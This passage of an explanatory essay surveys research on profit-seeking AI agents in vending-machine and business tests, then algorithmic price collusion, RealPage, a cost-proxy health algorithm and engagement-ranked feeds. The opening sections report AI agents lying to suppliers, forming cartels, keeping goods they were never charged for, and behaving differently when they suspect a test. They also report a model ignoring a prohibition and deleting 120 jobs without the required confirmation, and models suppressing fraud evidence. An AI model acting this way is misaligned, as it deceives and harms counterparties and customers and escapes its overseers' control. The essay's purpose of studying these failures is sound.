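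The testers count a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This rule is sensible because models often misremember prices, but it probably misses some lies and does little to show how serious the ones it catches are. Some human buyers also bluff about competing offers, whereas few people would defend keeping goods that a supplier forgot to charge for.

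### Whether the agents thought it was real

One objection to all these results is that the agents may have known nobody was getting hurt. There is some evidence for this in the logs, where Fable 5 wrote that it could skip a refund because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". People can lie in poker and betray allies in board games but be honest at work, and an agent that thinks the vending machine is a game may likewise be honest in a real business.

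But suspicion also made some agents more careful. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 sometimes considered what penalties the simulation might include, and turned down collusion because it was risky and probably against the rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had explained similar refusals by saying that ethics mattered more than short-term gains. Suspecting a test could make an agent behave either better or worse in a simulation than it would in a shop where it expected no one to check.

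The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, recognised the test and recalled details of the scientific paper about it, including how the simulation calculates demand. The model took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and treated customer complaints as exam questions. It ordered too little to get wholesale prices, bargained weakly and came 12th. In this case, suspicion seems mainly to have made the model's business decisions timid.

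An AI agent that believes it is in a simulation may still refuse to do some things. Fable 5 lied and colluded but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to make it. If it had thought that nothing in the simulation mattered, it would have had no reason to refuse. Andon Labs tentatively suggests that the model avoids acts that are easy to detect, whatever harm they do. Alternatively, its training may have covered insurance fraud more thoroughly than haggling. Under either explanation, a company couldn't safely treat the refusals it had seen as evidence of good character.

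An agent that excuses misconduct because it believes it is in a simulation may believe the same when the shop is real, since a real business and a simulated one can look alike through an email inbox.

### Shops with real customers

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. Staff talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods, and it sold some items for less than they had cost. Being told to make a profit did not make this model ruthless. But Sonnet 3.7 was much less capable than the models of 2026, so the difference from the simulations could be due to the model as much as to the real customers.

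By August 2025 Andon Labs had installed seven real machines in the offices of AI and related companies. The company's *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports six models, more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales, and says that Andon Labs monitored the agents for misbehaviour as well as ability. Customers could request products by writing to the agents on Slack, a workplace messaging service. These customers are unusual, because people who work at AI companies are familiar with AI agents and may enjoy trying to outwit them.

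Andon Labs' trial of newer models, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, began on 30 November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five real online businesses. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that each business received $1,000, a bank account and a debit card. The rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours. All 15 businesses lost money.

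| Model | Sales across five businesses | Average result per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | −$89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | −$203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | −$256 |

Astra came first without selling anything, mainly because it spent little. Measuring profit over only 77 hours rewards an agent for not investing, which is the same error of scope as in Bing's short experiments. The trial is also weak evidence about misconduct, because twelve sales give an agent few chances to refuse a refund and the rules had already forbidden some of the likely abuses. A proper test of the vending results would need a business that trades for months, with enough customers to complain and suppliers who can be misled.

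### What Anthropic's own tests found

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in the same month as the July Arena games, gives a more favourable assessment of Opus 5. It calls Opus 5 Anthropic's most aligned model to date on an automated audit. In about 3,200 sessions per model, one AI system put the model into simulated situations and another scored its behaviour. Opus 5 did better overall than Opus 4.8 and deceived users much less.

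Andon Labs ranked the two models in the opposite order, finding no lies to suppliers by Opus 4.8 and many by Opus 5. Both findings can be true, because a model could deceive its users less without becoming more honest with anyone else. Anthropic's measure of user deception covers the people a model works for or talks with as an assistant. In the vending test, Opus 5 worked for the company that owned the machine and lied to suppliers and competitors on that company's behalf.

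The situations also differ. Before publication, Anthropic had another of its models review the assessment. The review recommended acknowledging the audit's limited coverage of settings with several agents, and Anthropic agreed to add analysis of these in future. The card has no section on Vending-Bench, although Anthropic included Andon Labs' testing in its card for an earlier model, Mythos Preview, according to Latent Space's *Reality*. An average over some 1,600 scenarios can also improve while behaviour in one kind of scenario gets worse.

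According to the card, Opus 5 voiced suspicion of being tested less often than Opus 4.8 did, yet it proposed or joined cartels in every Arena game. This would count against the idea that suspicion drives the misconduct, but Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity and found cases in which it seemed aware of a grader without mentioning one. In one of these cases, outside training, the model used a command its instructions prohibited, after arguing in its reasoning that the rule didn't apply. Written reasoning is therefore an unreliable guide to what an agent believes about its situation.

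That incident matters for any company planning to control a profit-seeking agent with written rules. According to the card, Opus 5 ignores explicit constraints about as often as Opus 4.8. In another example, Opus 5 received a reminder to get fresh confirmation before deleting data. It treated the user's earlier request to "clean up the batch" as sufficient and deleted 120 jobs.

### When the stakes are higher than a refund

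Thomas Rivasseau's study *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested 16 recent models in a scenario where protecting the company's profits meant suppressing evidence of fraud and of serious harm to a person. Most of the models suppressed the evidence, but some consistently behaved well.

The researchers designed this fictional scenario to put pressure on the models, so the result doesn't show how often an agent in an ordinary office would do this. It does show that the conduct in the vending tests isn't confined to haggling, where bluffing can be considered acceptable. If some models can refuse in the same situation, the instruction to serve the company can't be the whole explanation, and developers can do something about this behaviour.

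### The people who set the goal

In the vending tests, the researchers set a goal and left the means to the agents, who lied without being asked to. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 studies, with more than 8,000 people, on how delegating in this way affects the person giving the instructions.

In the basic task, participants reported the result of a die roll and earned more for a higher number, so they could gain by lying. When they reported the number themselves, about 95% were honest. Other participants delegated the report to a machine, and the researchers varied how these participants could instruct it. Some wrote a rule for what to report for each result. Some chose the examples the machine would learn from, and others set a goal on a scale from accuracy to profit.

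About three quarters of the people who wrote rules stayed honest, compared with only 12% to 16% of those who set a goal. The result held whether people chose to delegate or had to. Someone who writes "if the die shows two, report six" has to state the lie explicitly. Moving a setting towards profit has the same effect but feels like an ordinary business decision.

The experiment was online and the sums were small, and some participants may have taken a scale marked "profit" as an invitation to cheat. Still, the studies isolate the effect of how people instruct the AI, which the vending tests can't. Participants who set goals and those who wrote rules did the same task for the same reward, so the difference in honesty came from the way they gave the instruction. The person here has a fair idea of what the machine will do and is more comfortable not saying it, unlike the AI in Beale and colleagues'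 unethical optimisation principle, which overlooks the penalty.

In later studies, participants wrote their instructions in plain language, and either people or language models carried them out. When told to cheat outright, the people often refused, while the language models mostly complied. Köbis and colleagues then added warnings to the models' instructions. General reminders about fairness had little effect. Explicitly banning that form of cheating worked best, but it usually reduced the cheating without ending it. The models were older than those in the 2026 vending tests, and newer ones may refuse more often or comply in subtler ways.

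TechRepublic gives companies much the same advice. It says the prompt that tells an agent to maximise profit should also forbid false claims to suppliers, price coordination and the refusal of valid refunds. Someone has to foresee misconduct to ban it this specifically. A list based on Opus 5's behaviour in July would not have covered what GPT-6 Sol did in September, when it kept goods a supplier had never charged for and went on selling stock it had promised to withdraw.

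## Pricing and cost-prediction software in real markets

The vending agents formed their cartels by email, so an owner could read the messages. Pricing programs can also keep prices high without contacting one another. Regulators find this harder to deal with, because competition law mostly targets agreements between firms, and here there may be no agreement.

### How separate programs learn to keep prices high

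Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put two simple learning programs in a simulated market. Each sold one product, saw both firms' previous prices and chose among 15 possible prices, with long-run profit as its only goal. The programs used a method called Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates. The table has one entry for every price the program could charge after every pair of previous prices, or 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. After each period the program updates one of them:

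new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this period + δ × best estimate for the next period)

Here α sets how quickly new results replace old ones, and δ sets how much future profit counts (0.95 in the main tests). The programs choose prices at random to begin with, then increasingly pick the price with the highest estimate. Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome as a share of the way from competition to monopoly:

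profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Competitive profit is what a firm earns when neither firm could earn more this period by changing only its own price. Monopoly profit is what each firm would earn if a single owner set both prices. Across a wide range of learning settings, the average gain was between 70% and 90%.

A firm that charges a high price can normally win customers by undercutting its rival. The next table shows why these programs didn't undercut each other. It uses Calvano and colleagues' demand formula, a cost of $1 per unit, and an invented figure of 1,000 potential customers per period.

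| Situation | A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | $1.47 | $1.47 | $222 | $222 |
| Both keep prices high | $1.78 | $1.78 | $323 | $323 |
| A undercuts B | $1.60 | $1.78 | $355 | $225 |
| B retaliates, A follows | $1.54 | $1.54 | $250 | $250 |
| Monopoly | $1.92 | $1.92 | $337 | $337 |

The programs often settled on a price of $1.78. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price from there, the other cut its own by about 13%, to roughly $1.54, however large the first cut had been. Prices then usually took five to seven periods to climb back. In the table, firm A gains $32 by undercutting but earns $73 less than usual in the next period, and it keeps earning less than usual until prices recover. In the experiment, such a cut reduced the cutter's long-run profit by 3–4% on average. When prices stay high, customers who buy pay $1.78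 instead of $1.47, and only 828 of the 1,000 buy anything, compared with 943 under competition.

Economists call the retaliation a punishment, a term that describes the pattern of prices and implies no intent. The pattern matters because high prices alone could mean that the programs had learned badly. An earlier experiment by Waltman and Kaymak had found the equivalent of high prices even among programs that could not punish rivals because they had no memory of their behaviour. Calvano and colleagues' programs, by contrast, priced almost competitively when they had no memory. They also did so when they gave little weight to future profits, with a profit gain of only 16% at a δ of 0.35. Adding competitors reduced the gain less, leaving it still large at 64% for three firms and 56% for four.

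### Language models with the same goal

The main reason to doubt that this happens in real shops is that the programs learn slowly. With typical settings, they needed about 850,000 periods to settle down, which is about eight years at one price change every five minutes. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but when Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered in less than a tenth of the original time, though not quite to its former level.

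Language models don't need this training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put pairs of GPT-4 agents in the same simulated market for 300 periods. They told each agent to maximise long-run profit but didn't tell it who or what its competitor was. The agents couldn't communicate, but their prices quickly rose above the competitive level.

The researchers compared two prompts, with 21 runs of each. One repeated that the agent should not do anything to undermine profitability, and the other mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. A shopkeeper could easily write either sentence without thinking about competition. Both prompts led to high prices, but the first brought profits close to the monopoly level.

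To find out why the agents avoided price cuts, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent's next price rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup on average. A sentence about undercutting lowered prices by a similar amount. This is better evidence than an agent's stated reasoning, which researchers in the vending studies mostly had to rely on. Still, only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars, so avoiding them is probably only part of the explanation. The agents also retaliated mildly. When a competitor cut its price by a dollar, an agent's next price fell by about 10 cents on average under the first prompt and 2 cents under the second.

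Fish and colleagues found similar results with the newer GPT-5.2, with random noise and with competitors that used different pricing agents. But the market remained simple, with constant costs and a rival whose price was always visible. Among the complications that Calvano and colleagues had tested, a competitor entering and leaving the market at random had a large effect, as the profit gain fell below 60% and many price cuts became profitable. They tested each complication separately, but a real market has all of them together. Economic theory doesn't settle the question either, because software that forecasts demand better may also show a firm when undercutting would be profitable.

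### German petrol stations

Germany's petrol stations must disclose their prices, which gives researchers a detailed nationwide record. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used this record to study what happened after AI pricing software became widely available there in 2017. They had no list of the stations that used the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how often a station adjusted its price, by how much, and how fast it reacted to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these three measures changed within eight weeks.

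Stations that buy software may differ from those that don't, for example by having better managers. The researchers therefore used differences between brands, because a station is more likely to adopt the software if its brand's headquarters supports it, whatever the station's own manager is like. They then compared margins, which are the pump price minus the wholesale price.

Clark and Ershov (2023), two members of the team, summarised a later version in an article with the same main title. That version used four signs of adoption and a stricter four-week window, and its estimates are larger.

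| Finding | 2020 draft | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Stations that count as adopters | About 30% | About 20% |
| Average rise in margin after adoption | 9% | 15% |
| Rise where all local stations adopted | 28% (two stations) | Almost 40% (two or three stations) |
| Stations with no local competitor | No significant change | Much weaker effect |

Stations without competitors are the most informative comparison, because their margins should also have risen if the software merely predicted demand better. In the draft, their margins stayed the same, as did margins in two-station markets where only one station adopted the software. The published paper, by Assad and colleagues (2024), retains both contrasts. Where both stations adopted, margins began to rise only about a year later, which is consistent with programs slowly learning not to compete. Stations in markets where all had adopted also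 became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase.

The 28% rise in margin is only 2.2 cents a litre, or about €1.10 on a 50-litre tank. The exact size is uncertain. When the researchers isolated the effect using local broadband quality instead of the brand's behaviour, their estimates were about five times larger. A headquarters that introduced the software might have changed its pricing policy at the same time. Neighbouring stations may also have bought the same product, which could have coordinated their prices without either station learning anything about its rival. The researchers say they know of no direct evidence that any of the firms behaved anticompetitively.

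### When the software lowers prices

Friberg (2025), in *Pricing Algorithms*, studied Swedish stations between 2021 and 2023 and knew exactly which algorithm each one used, so he didn't have to infer it. The few stations that used AI changed their prices much more often. Their margins were somewhat lower on average, though they charged relatively more during the afternoon peak. The lower margins don't necessarily contradict the German result. With so few AI stations, most probably competed with stations that set prices in other ways, and in Germany a lone adopter in a two-station market didn't raise margins either.

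Defenders of pricing software say that it should often lead to lower prices. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that the software helps firms find the right price faster, which directs goods to the people who value them most and attracts new suppliers where prices are high. PYMNTS's *Between Efficiency and Illegality* adds that firms can save money on setting prices and managing stock.

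A profit objective can help customers. Suppose a landlord has 100 flats and lets 90 of them at $2,000 a month, for a total of $180,000. If software finds that a rent of $1,900 would fill 97 flats, revenue rises to $184,300 and seven more households have somewhere to live. The argument is weaker where incomes differ greatly, because the household that will pay the most for a flat may not be the one that needs it most. It also depends on landlords competing, because if each could count on the others not to cut rents, software with the same objective might recommend keeping rents high.

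### The RealPage cases

American renters accused their landlords of using software for this purpose. Starting in late 2022, they sued RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents, and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and managers. The Justice Department later brought its own case, alleging that RealPage's software set rents using private information shared by competing landlords and had features to limit rent decreases.

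The RealPage cases differ from the laboratory experiments, where each program saw only its rival's public prices and learned the rest by trial and error. Landlords who give the same company their private data and follow its recommendations don't need programs that learn to punish one another in order to coordinate rents. The cases are therefore mainly evidence about the risks of sharing data and software.

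RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025 without paying damages or admitting wrongdoing (Rico, 2025, Associated Press). A federal judge in North Carolina approved the deal in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The deal bars RealPage from using competitors' private data when it calculates a rent, and any private data it uses to train its models must be at least 12 months old. RealPage must also remove or redesign the features that limited rent decreases, and accept a court-appointed monitor.

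These rules restrict what the software may use, but it can still search for the most profitable rent. They should make direct coordination harder, though they might do little against programs that learn from public prices alone, as Calvano and colleagues' programs did.

A Tennessee court ended the renters' case in October 2026 by approving settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). The settlements cover people who rented homes in buildings licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025. According to the official settlement website, the settling companies deny wrongdoing and the court has not decided who is right. Like Meta's settlements, these are weak evidence of harm, and they don't establish whether the software raised rents or by how much. Some local cases continued separately.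 Law360's *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case* describes two settlements with the District of Columbia in September.

### Objectives that firms keep to themselves

Nationwide price data can reveal an effect of two cents a litre, which drivers would never notice, but they seldom show what a firm set its software to maximise. Clark and Ershov note that developers publish little about their algorithms. According to Assad and colleagues, one supplier of petrol-pricing software aims to maximise a station's profit, but owners can choose another goal, such as keeping their market share, or set a minimum price. If a brand had set a minimum price, the higher margins would partly result from a human decision.

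Firms also have legal reasons to say little. Fish and colleagues quote a law firm's advice not to disclose information about pricing algorithms publicly, because regulators might treat the disclosure as a signal to competitors. Calvano and colleagues suggest that courts and competition authorities could instead demand the program and test it in a simulation of the industry. An investigator could then cut a simulated rival's price and watch how the program responds, as the researchers did. A human manager would be much harder to test this way because they would know about the test.

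### Predicting cost instead of illness

Researchers can diagnose a faulty objective much more precisely when they know what the objective is. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The program affected millions of people and gave each patient a risk score. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

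The program predicted how much each patient's care would cost and used that as a proxy for how much care the patient needed. Suppose two people have equally severe diabetes. One sees doctors easily and costs $12,000 a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and costs $8,000. Even a program that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the second person as needing less care. The American health system spends less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so the program systematically underestimated how much care Black patients needed.

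Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that correcting the disparity would raise the Black share of patients who received extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. When they stopped the program from using cost as a proxy for need, the racial bias in predicting who needed extra care disappeared, according to a summary in the journal *Science*. They also worked with the program's manufacturer to try a smaller change, using an index that combined predicted cost with predicted health, and this reduced the bias by 84%.

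This program's designers had chosen the wrong thing to predict, for understandable reasons. The program didn't search for a way to raise a score at anyone's expense, as the pricing programs did. Obermeyer told Scientific American that cost sums up a person's medical needs efficiently and that many data sets already contain it. The extra-care programmes were also meant to save money by preventing serious complications, and predicted cost is a more sensible target for that purpose. A hospital that mainly wanted to reduce its spending might therefore see little wrong with the original program, even though the program passed over sick people whose care had so far been cheap.

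## Randomised experiments on feeds ranked by engagement

Obermeyer and colleagues could compare patients' costs with how ill they were because medical records included both. Social media companies know in detail what people watch and click, but much less about whether people are glad they did. Randomised experiments provide some of this missing information by giving people different feeds and comparing how much they use the platform, how they feel and what they think. Two mathematical models give reasons to expect that greater use will not always mean greater welfare.

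### Crisps and salad

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, imagine a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host could refill the bowl, assuming that the guest loves crisps, but the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the host could safely refill it. The platform in their model likewise aims only to make its users happy, but has to judge their happiness by their behaviour.

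Each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. A post appeals to the impulsive self with probability p, and the user then keeps scrolling without deciding to. If the post doesn't appeal to the impulsive self, the reflective self can choose to leave. The reflective self gets an average value v from each post while it is interested, and it stays interested after each post with probability q. Looking at a post also takes time that would be worth W elsewhere.

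posts per visit = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

value per visit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

In each formula, the term with q covers the part of the visit the user wants, and the term with p covers the scrolling after they have had enough. The table uses v = 2 and W = 1.

| Feed | p | q | Posts per visit | Value per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.9 | 11 | 9 |
| Harder to put down | 0.9 | 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
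| Harder still to put down | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.5 | 0.944 | 19 | 17 |

An A/B test that measures the length of visits couldn't distinguish the second feed from the fourth, since both raise it from 11 posts to 19, even though one removes nearly all the value of a visit and the other almost doubles it. With p at 0.95, a visit would be worth −9, so the user would stop coming. Engagement can therefore climb steadily and then collapse. The collapse depends on users knowing their own weakness, and someone who underestimates it might keep visiting even though the visits leave them worse off.

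In this model, autoplay, one of the features at issue in the Los Angeles addiction trial, would give the impulsive self more control. But the model doesn't show how much of any real feed appeals mainly to impulse.

### Creators who learn what the ranking rewards

Kleinberg and colleagues treat the available posts as fixed. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who respond to the ranking. A creator can improve a post's quality, which takes a lot of effort, or add tricks such as sensational wording, which take little. Both raise engagement, but readers like only the quality, and they won't read a post if doing so would leave them worse off than skipping it.

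Suppose a plain post is worth 1 to a reader. Each unit of quality raises that value by 1 and each unit of sensationalism lowers it by 1, but both raise the engagement score by 1. Adding sensationalism takes the creator no effort. A post with 2 units of quality is worth 3, so its creator can add 3 units of sensationalism before readers leave. This raises its engagement score from 2 to 5 and reduces its value to the reader to zero. Every creator who wants to be seen has to do the same.

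If the platform instead picked at random among posts that people were willing to read, creators would have no reason to put effort into quality or tricks. Readers would get plain posts worth 1, which is better than zero. This result holds only if plain posts have some value and the platform has no better way to reward quality. Ranking by quality would do better, but a platform often can't observe quality directly.

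In this model, better posts also tend to contain more tricks, because higher quality lets a creator add more of them. Immorlica and colleagues found the same association in a set of tweets. In the model, making tricks harder to use can also lower the average quality of what people read, because creators who use fewer tricks need less quality to make up for them.

### What Twitter's algorithm picked

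In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 American users of Twitter (now X) for an experiment that needed no help from the company. Some took part more than once, making 1,730 sessions in total. In each session, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose for that person and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. The participant then answered questions about all of them in random order.

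Of the political tweets the algorithm selected, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility to the other political side, compared with 38%. After reading the algorithm's political tweets, people felt worse about the other side by 0.17 standard deviations, a small effect by the usual conventions. However, the algorithm also showed people more tweets from the other side (16% of political tweets, compared with 11% in the chronological feed), so it didn't isolate them from opposing views.

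The researchers also asked whether people wanted to see tweets like these. Participants rated the algorithm's choices only slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, and rated its political choices lower, by 0.18. Twitter users whom the company had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer tweets a day, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which draws on a workshop with staff from seven platforms. The two sets of figures come from different people at different times, but together they suggest that the algorithm greatly increases how much people use the feed while only slightly increasing how much they like what it shows.

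The researchers simulated a feed ranked by what people say they want, reordering each person's roughly 20 tweets according to their answers. This feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, and made people happier. But it did this almost entirely by removing tweets from the other political side, including attacks on the reader's side, while attacks by the reader's side remained as common as before. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, the feed satisfied people's stated preferences just as well and avoided most of this problem.

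The simulation had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and half of those had already been selected for engagement, so it may understate what a platform could do. For example, the pool may have included no polite tweets from the other side.

### Hiding toxic posts

George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and three colleagues tested whether rude and hostile posts keep people on a platform. For six weeks in the summer of 2022, 742 people used a browser extension that tracked their activity on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For a randomly chosen group of them, the extension also hid any post or comment that at least one in five people would probably consider toxic. One of the team describes the experiment in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication.

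People in that group spent about 9% less time on Facebook each day, and saw and clicked fewer advertisements. An index of engagement across the three platforms fell by 0.054 standard deviations. Some of the lost time went to other social media, such as Reddit, so if only one company removes toxic posts, it may lose users to its rivals.

Less time on Facebook could mean that people missed something they enjoyed. To find out, the team ran a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to click through to the comments. The team then asked participants how much they would want to be paid to read similar posts in a future task, reasoning that people ask for more to do something unpleasant. The results were mixed, but some toxic posts lowered welfare by this measure while attracting more clicks. The measure is better than a click because people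 have to think about the experience before naming a price, but it covers only a single reading task and not months of exposure.

### A sleep reminder that kept people up

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms tried to reduce late-night viewing by asking 28 celebrities to record short, friendly videos telling viewers to go to bed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compared 100,000 users in a treatment group with 100,000 in a control group. When a treated user opened the app between 1am and 5am, the recommender slightly raised the reminder videos' scores until one appeared in that user's feed.

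During the campaign week, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the treatment group than in the control group, and total use was 2.18% higher. Eight weeks after the campaign ended, late-night use was still 3.6% higher. Only 18% of treated users had received a reminder, so the effect on them must have been much larger. Luo and colleagues estimate that it nearly doubled their late-night use during the campaign. That is a surprisingly large effect for a single video of under 30 seconds, and the experiment is worth repeating elsewhere.

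Luo and colleagues attribute this to what the recommender learned. If it had rarely shown someone celebrity videos, it had little data from which to learn that they liked them. The reminders produced new data, and the recommender changed the feed accordingly. Over the next eight weeks, the share of videos about games was 3.9% higher than in the control group, and the share about books was 2.4% lower. Categories that had tended to appear in the feeds of celebrity fans generally gained the most.

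The changed feeds are good evidence that the recommender adapted, but users may have changed too. The reminders might have worked as advertisements for light entertainment, and treated users did watch a larger share of what the platform recommended in almost every category. Oddly, celebrity videos themselves gained only 0.6% in those eight weeks, much less than games.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found no such adaptation when they hid toxic posts, as the platforms' algorithms kept selecting as much toxic content for the treated users as before. The researchers' extension removed posts after the platform had chosen them, whereas the Chinese platform changed the ranking itself and recorded how people responded.

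Luo and colleagues describe the new feeds as a better match for users' tastes. A recommender that learns only from what it has shown will miss some tastes, and *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) proposes a remedy. In its model, most users like popular posts and a minority prefer niche ones. Ranking by engagement can leave users much worse off, but a platform that starts with a mixture of posts and learns from people's choices can come close to the best result for both engagement and users. The sleep experiment measured viewing, but not sleep or whether people were glad they had stayed up, so it doesn't show whether a better match helped people who were watching at three in the morning.

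### Turning the algorithm off, and on

Researchers have focused most on political attitudes, especially affective polarisation, the dislike that supporters of one party feel for those of the other. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, and showed others fewer reshared posts or less from sources that shared their politics. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) note in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* that the results, mostly published in 2023, showed no detectable effect on polarisation or other political attitudes. The chronological feed did reduce time spent, by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

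*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) offers an alternative to the explanation that the algorithm has no influence on politics. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. About a quarter of the participants had already been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could study the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

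People who switched it on used X more and became more conservative on several current issues. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. People who switched it off showed no comparable change. Neither switch had a significant effect on affective polarisation or well-being.

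The accounts people followed help explain the difference. With the algorithm on, people began to follow more conservative activists, and those who switched it off kept following the same accounts. If the same is true of Facebook, a chronological feed in 2020 would have been full of posts from accounts that users had found through years of algorithmic recommendations. This explanation is uncertain because only about 1,200 participants had chosen a chronological feed, and they may have differed from the others in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

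X's algorithm promoted conservative posts more than liberal ones at the time, so the conservative shift is not a general result of ranking by engagement. Gauthier and colleagues note that such effects depend on the preferences of a platform's owner. However, any feed that gets people to follow new accounts could have effects that continue after they stop using it.

### Changing what the feed contains

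In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed exposure to only one kind of post, whereas switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once. A language model identified political posts that expressed attitudes such as contempt for the other party or support for undemocratic practices. A browser extension then moved these posts down the X feed for some participants and added more of them for others. In the summer of 2024, the 1,256 participants spent three days with their usual feed and seven with the altered one.

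Participants who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Nearly three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The changes had no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts, though Piccardi and colleagues acknowledge that a larger study might find one.

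Stray and colleagues ran that larger study on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 election. They held a competition for alternative ranking methods and added two of their own. They then assigned 9,386 people either to one of five methods or to their normal feeds. One method promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and curiosity. Another did the same and also demoted insults and outrage. A third added news from a range of credible sources, a fourth favoured posts likely to appeal to both parties, and the fifth showed posts that contradicted stereotypes of each party.

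Taken together, the five methods narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other party by 1.5 degrees, partly because people felt cooler towards their own. The result was statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold, but the researchers had planned to test ten outcomes, so it is only suggestive. They found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

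The effects on use were small and went both ways. People spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 less on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. The increase on X suggests that a platform's own ranking doesn't always maximise the time people spend there, and that some changes could help users without hurting the company.

But users also reported slightly worse experiences, mostly with the added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes. Those two methods replaced or diluted posts that people might have valued, and news is often unpleasant. An algorithm designed to benefit society can fail its users, as can one designed for engagement.

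*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* reports a field experiment on Bluesky, a social network whose open design lets researchers control how posts are ranked. The alternative algorithm it tested gave users a more accurate idea of what other people think is normal, without making the platform less enjoyable.

### Leaving altogether

In deactivation studies, participants stop using a platform completely. Gauthier and colleagues cite two such studies of Facebook. In 2018, deactivation reduced political polarisation. During the 2020 election, it reduced participants' reported support for Trump, but the effect missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. Kleinberg and colleagues cite evidence that people who leave social media during an experiment don't appear less happy, and some appear happier.

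If people are no worse off without a product that takes up much of their day, their use of it was a poor guide to its value. But these studies can't show whether the ranking was the cause, because a person who leaves Facebook loses friends' messages, arguments, news and advertisements all at once, and gains free time.

### Why the results differ

The next table compares the experiments on feeds and attitudes.

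| Change to the feed | Duration | Effect on use | Effect on feelings or opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter: algorithm's tweets compared with the latest ones | One session at a time | Not tested | Worse feelings about the other side just after reading |
| Facebook and Instagram: chronological feed | Three months | Down 20% and 10% | None detected |
| X: algorithm switched on | Seven weeks | Up | More conservative opinions, no change in polarisation |
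| X: algorithm switched off | Seven weeks | No significant change | None detected |
| X: fewer hostile political posts | Seven days | No significant change | 2.1 degrees warmer to the other party |
| Facebook, X and Reddit: five new rankings | Up to six months | Slightly down on two, up on X | Gap between parties 1.5 degrees narrower |

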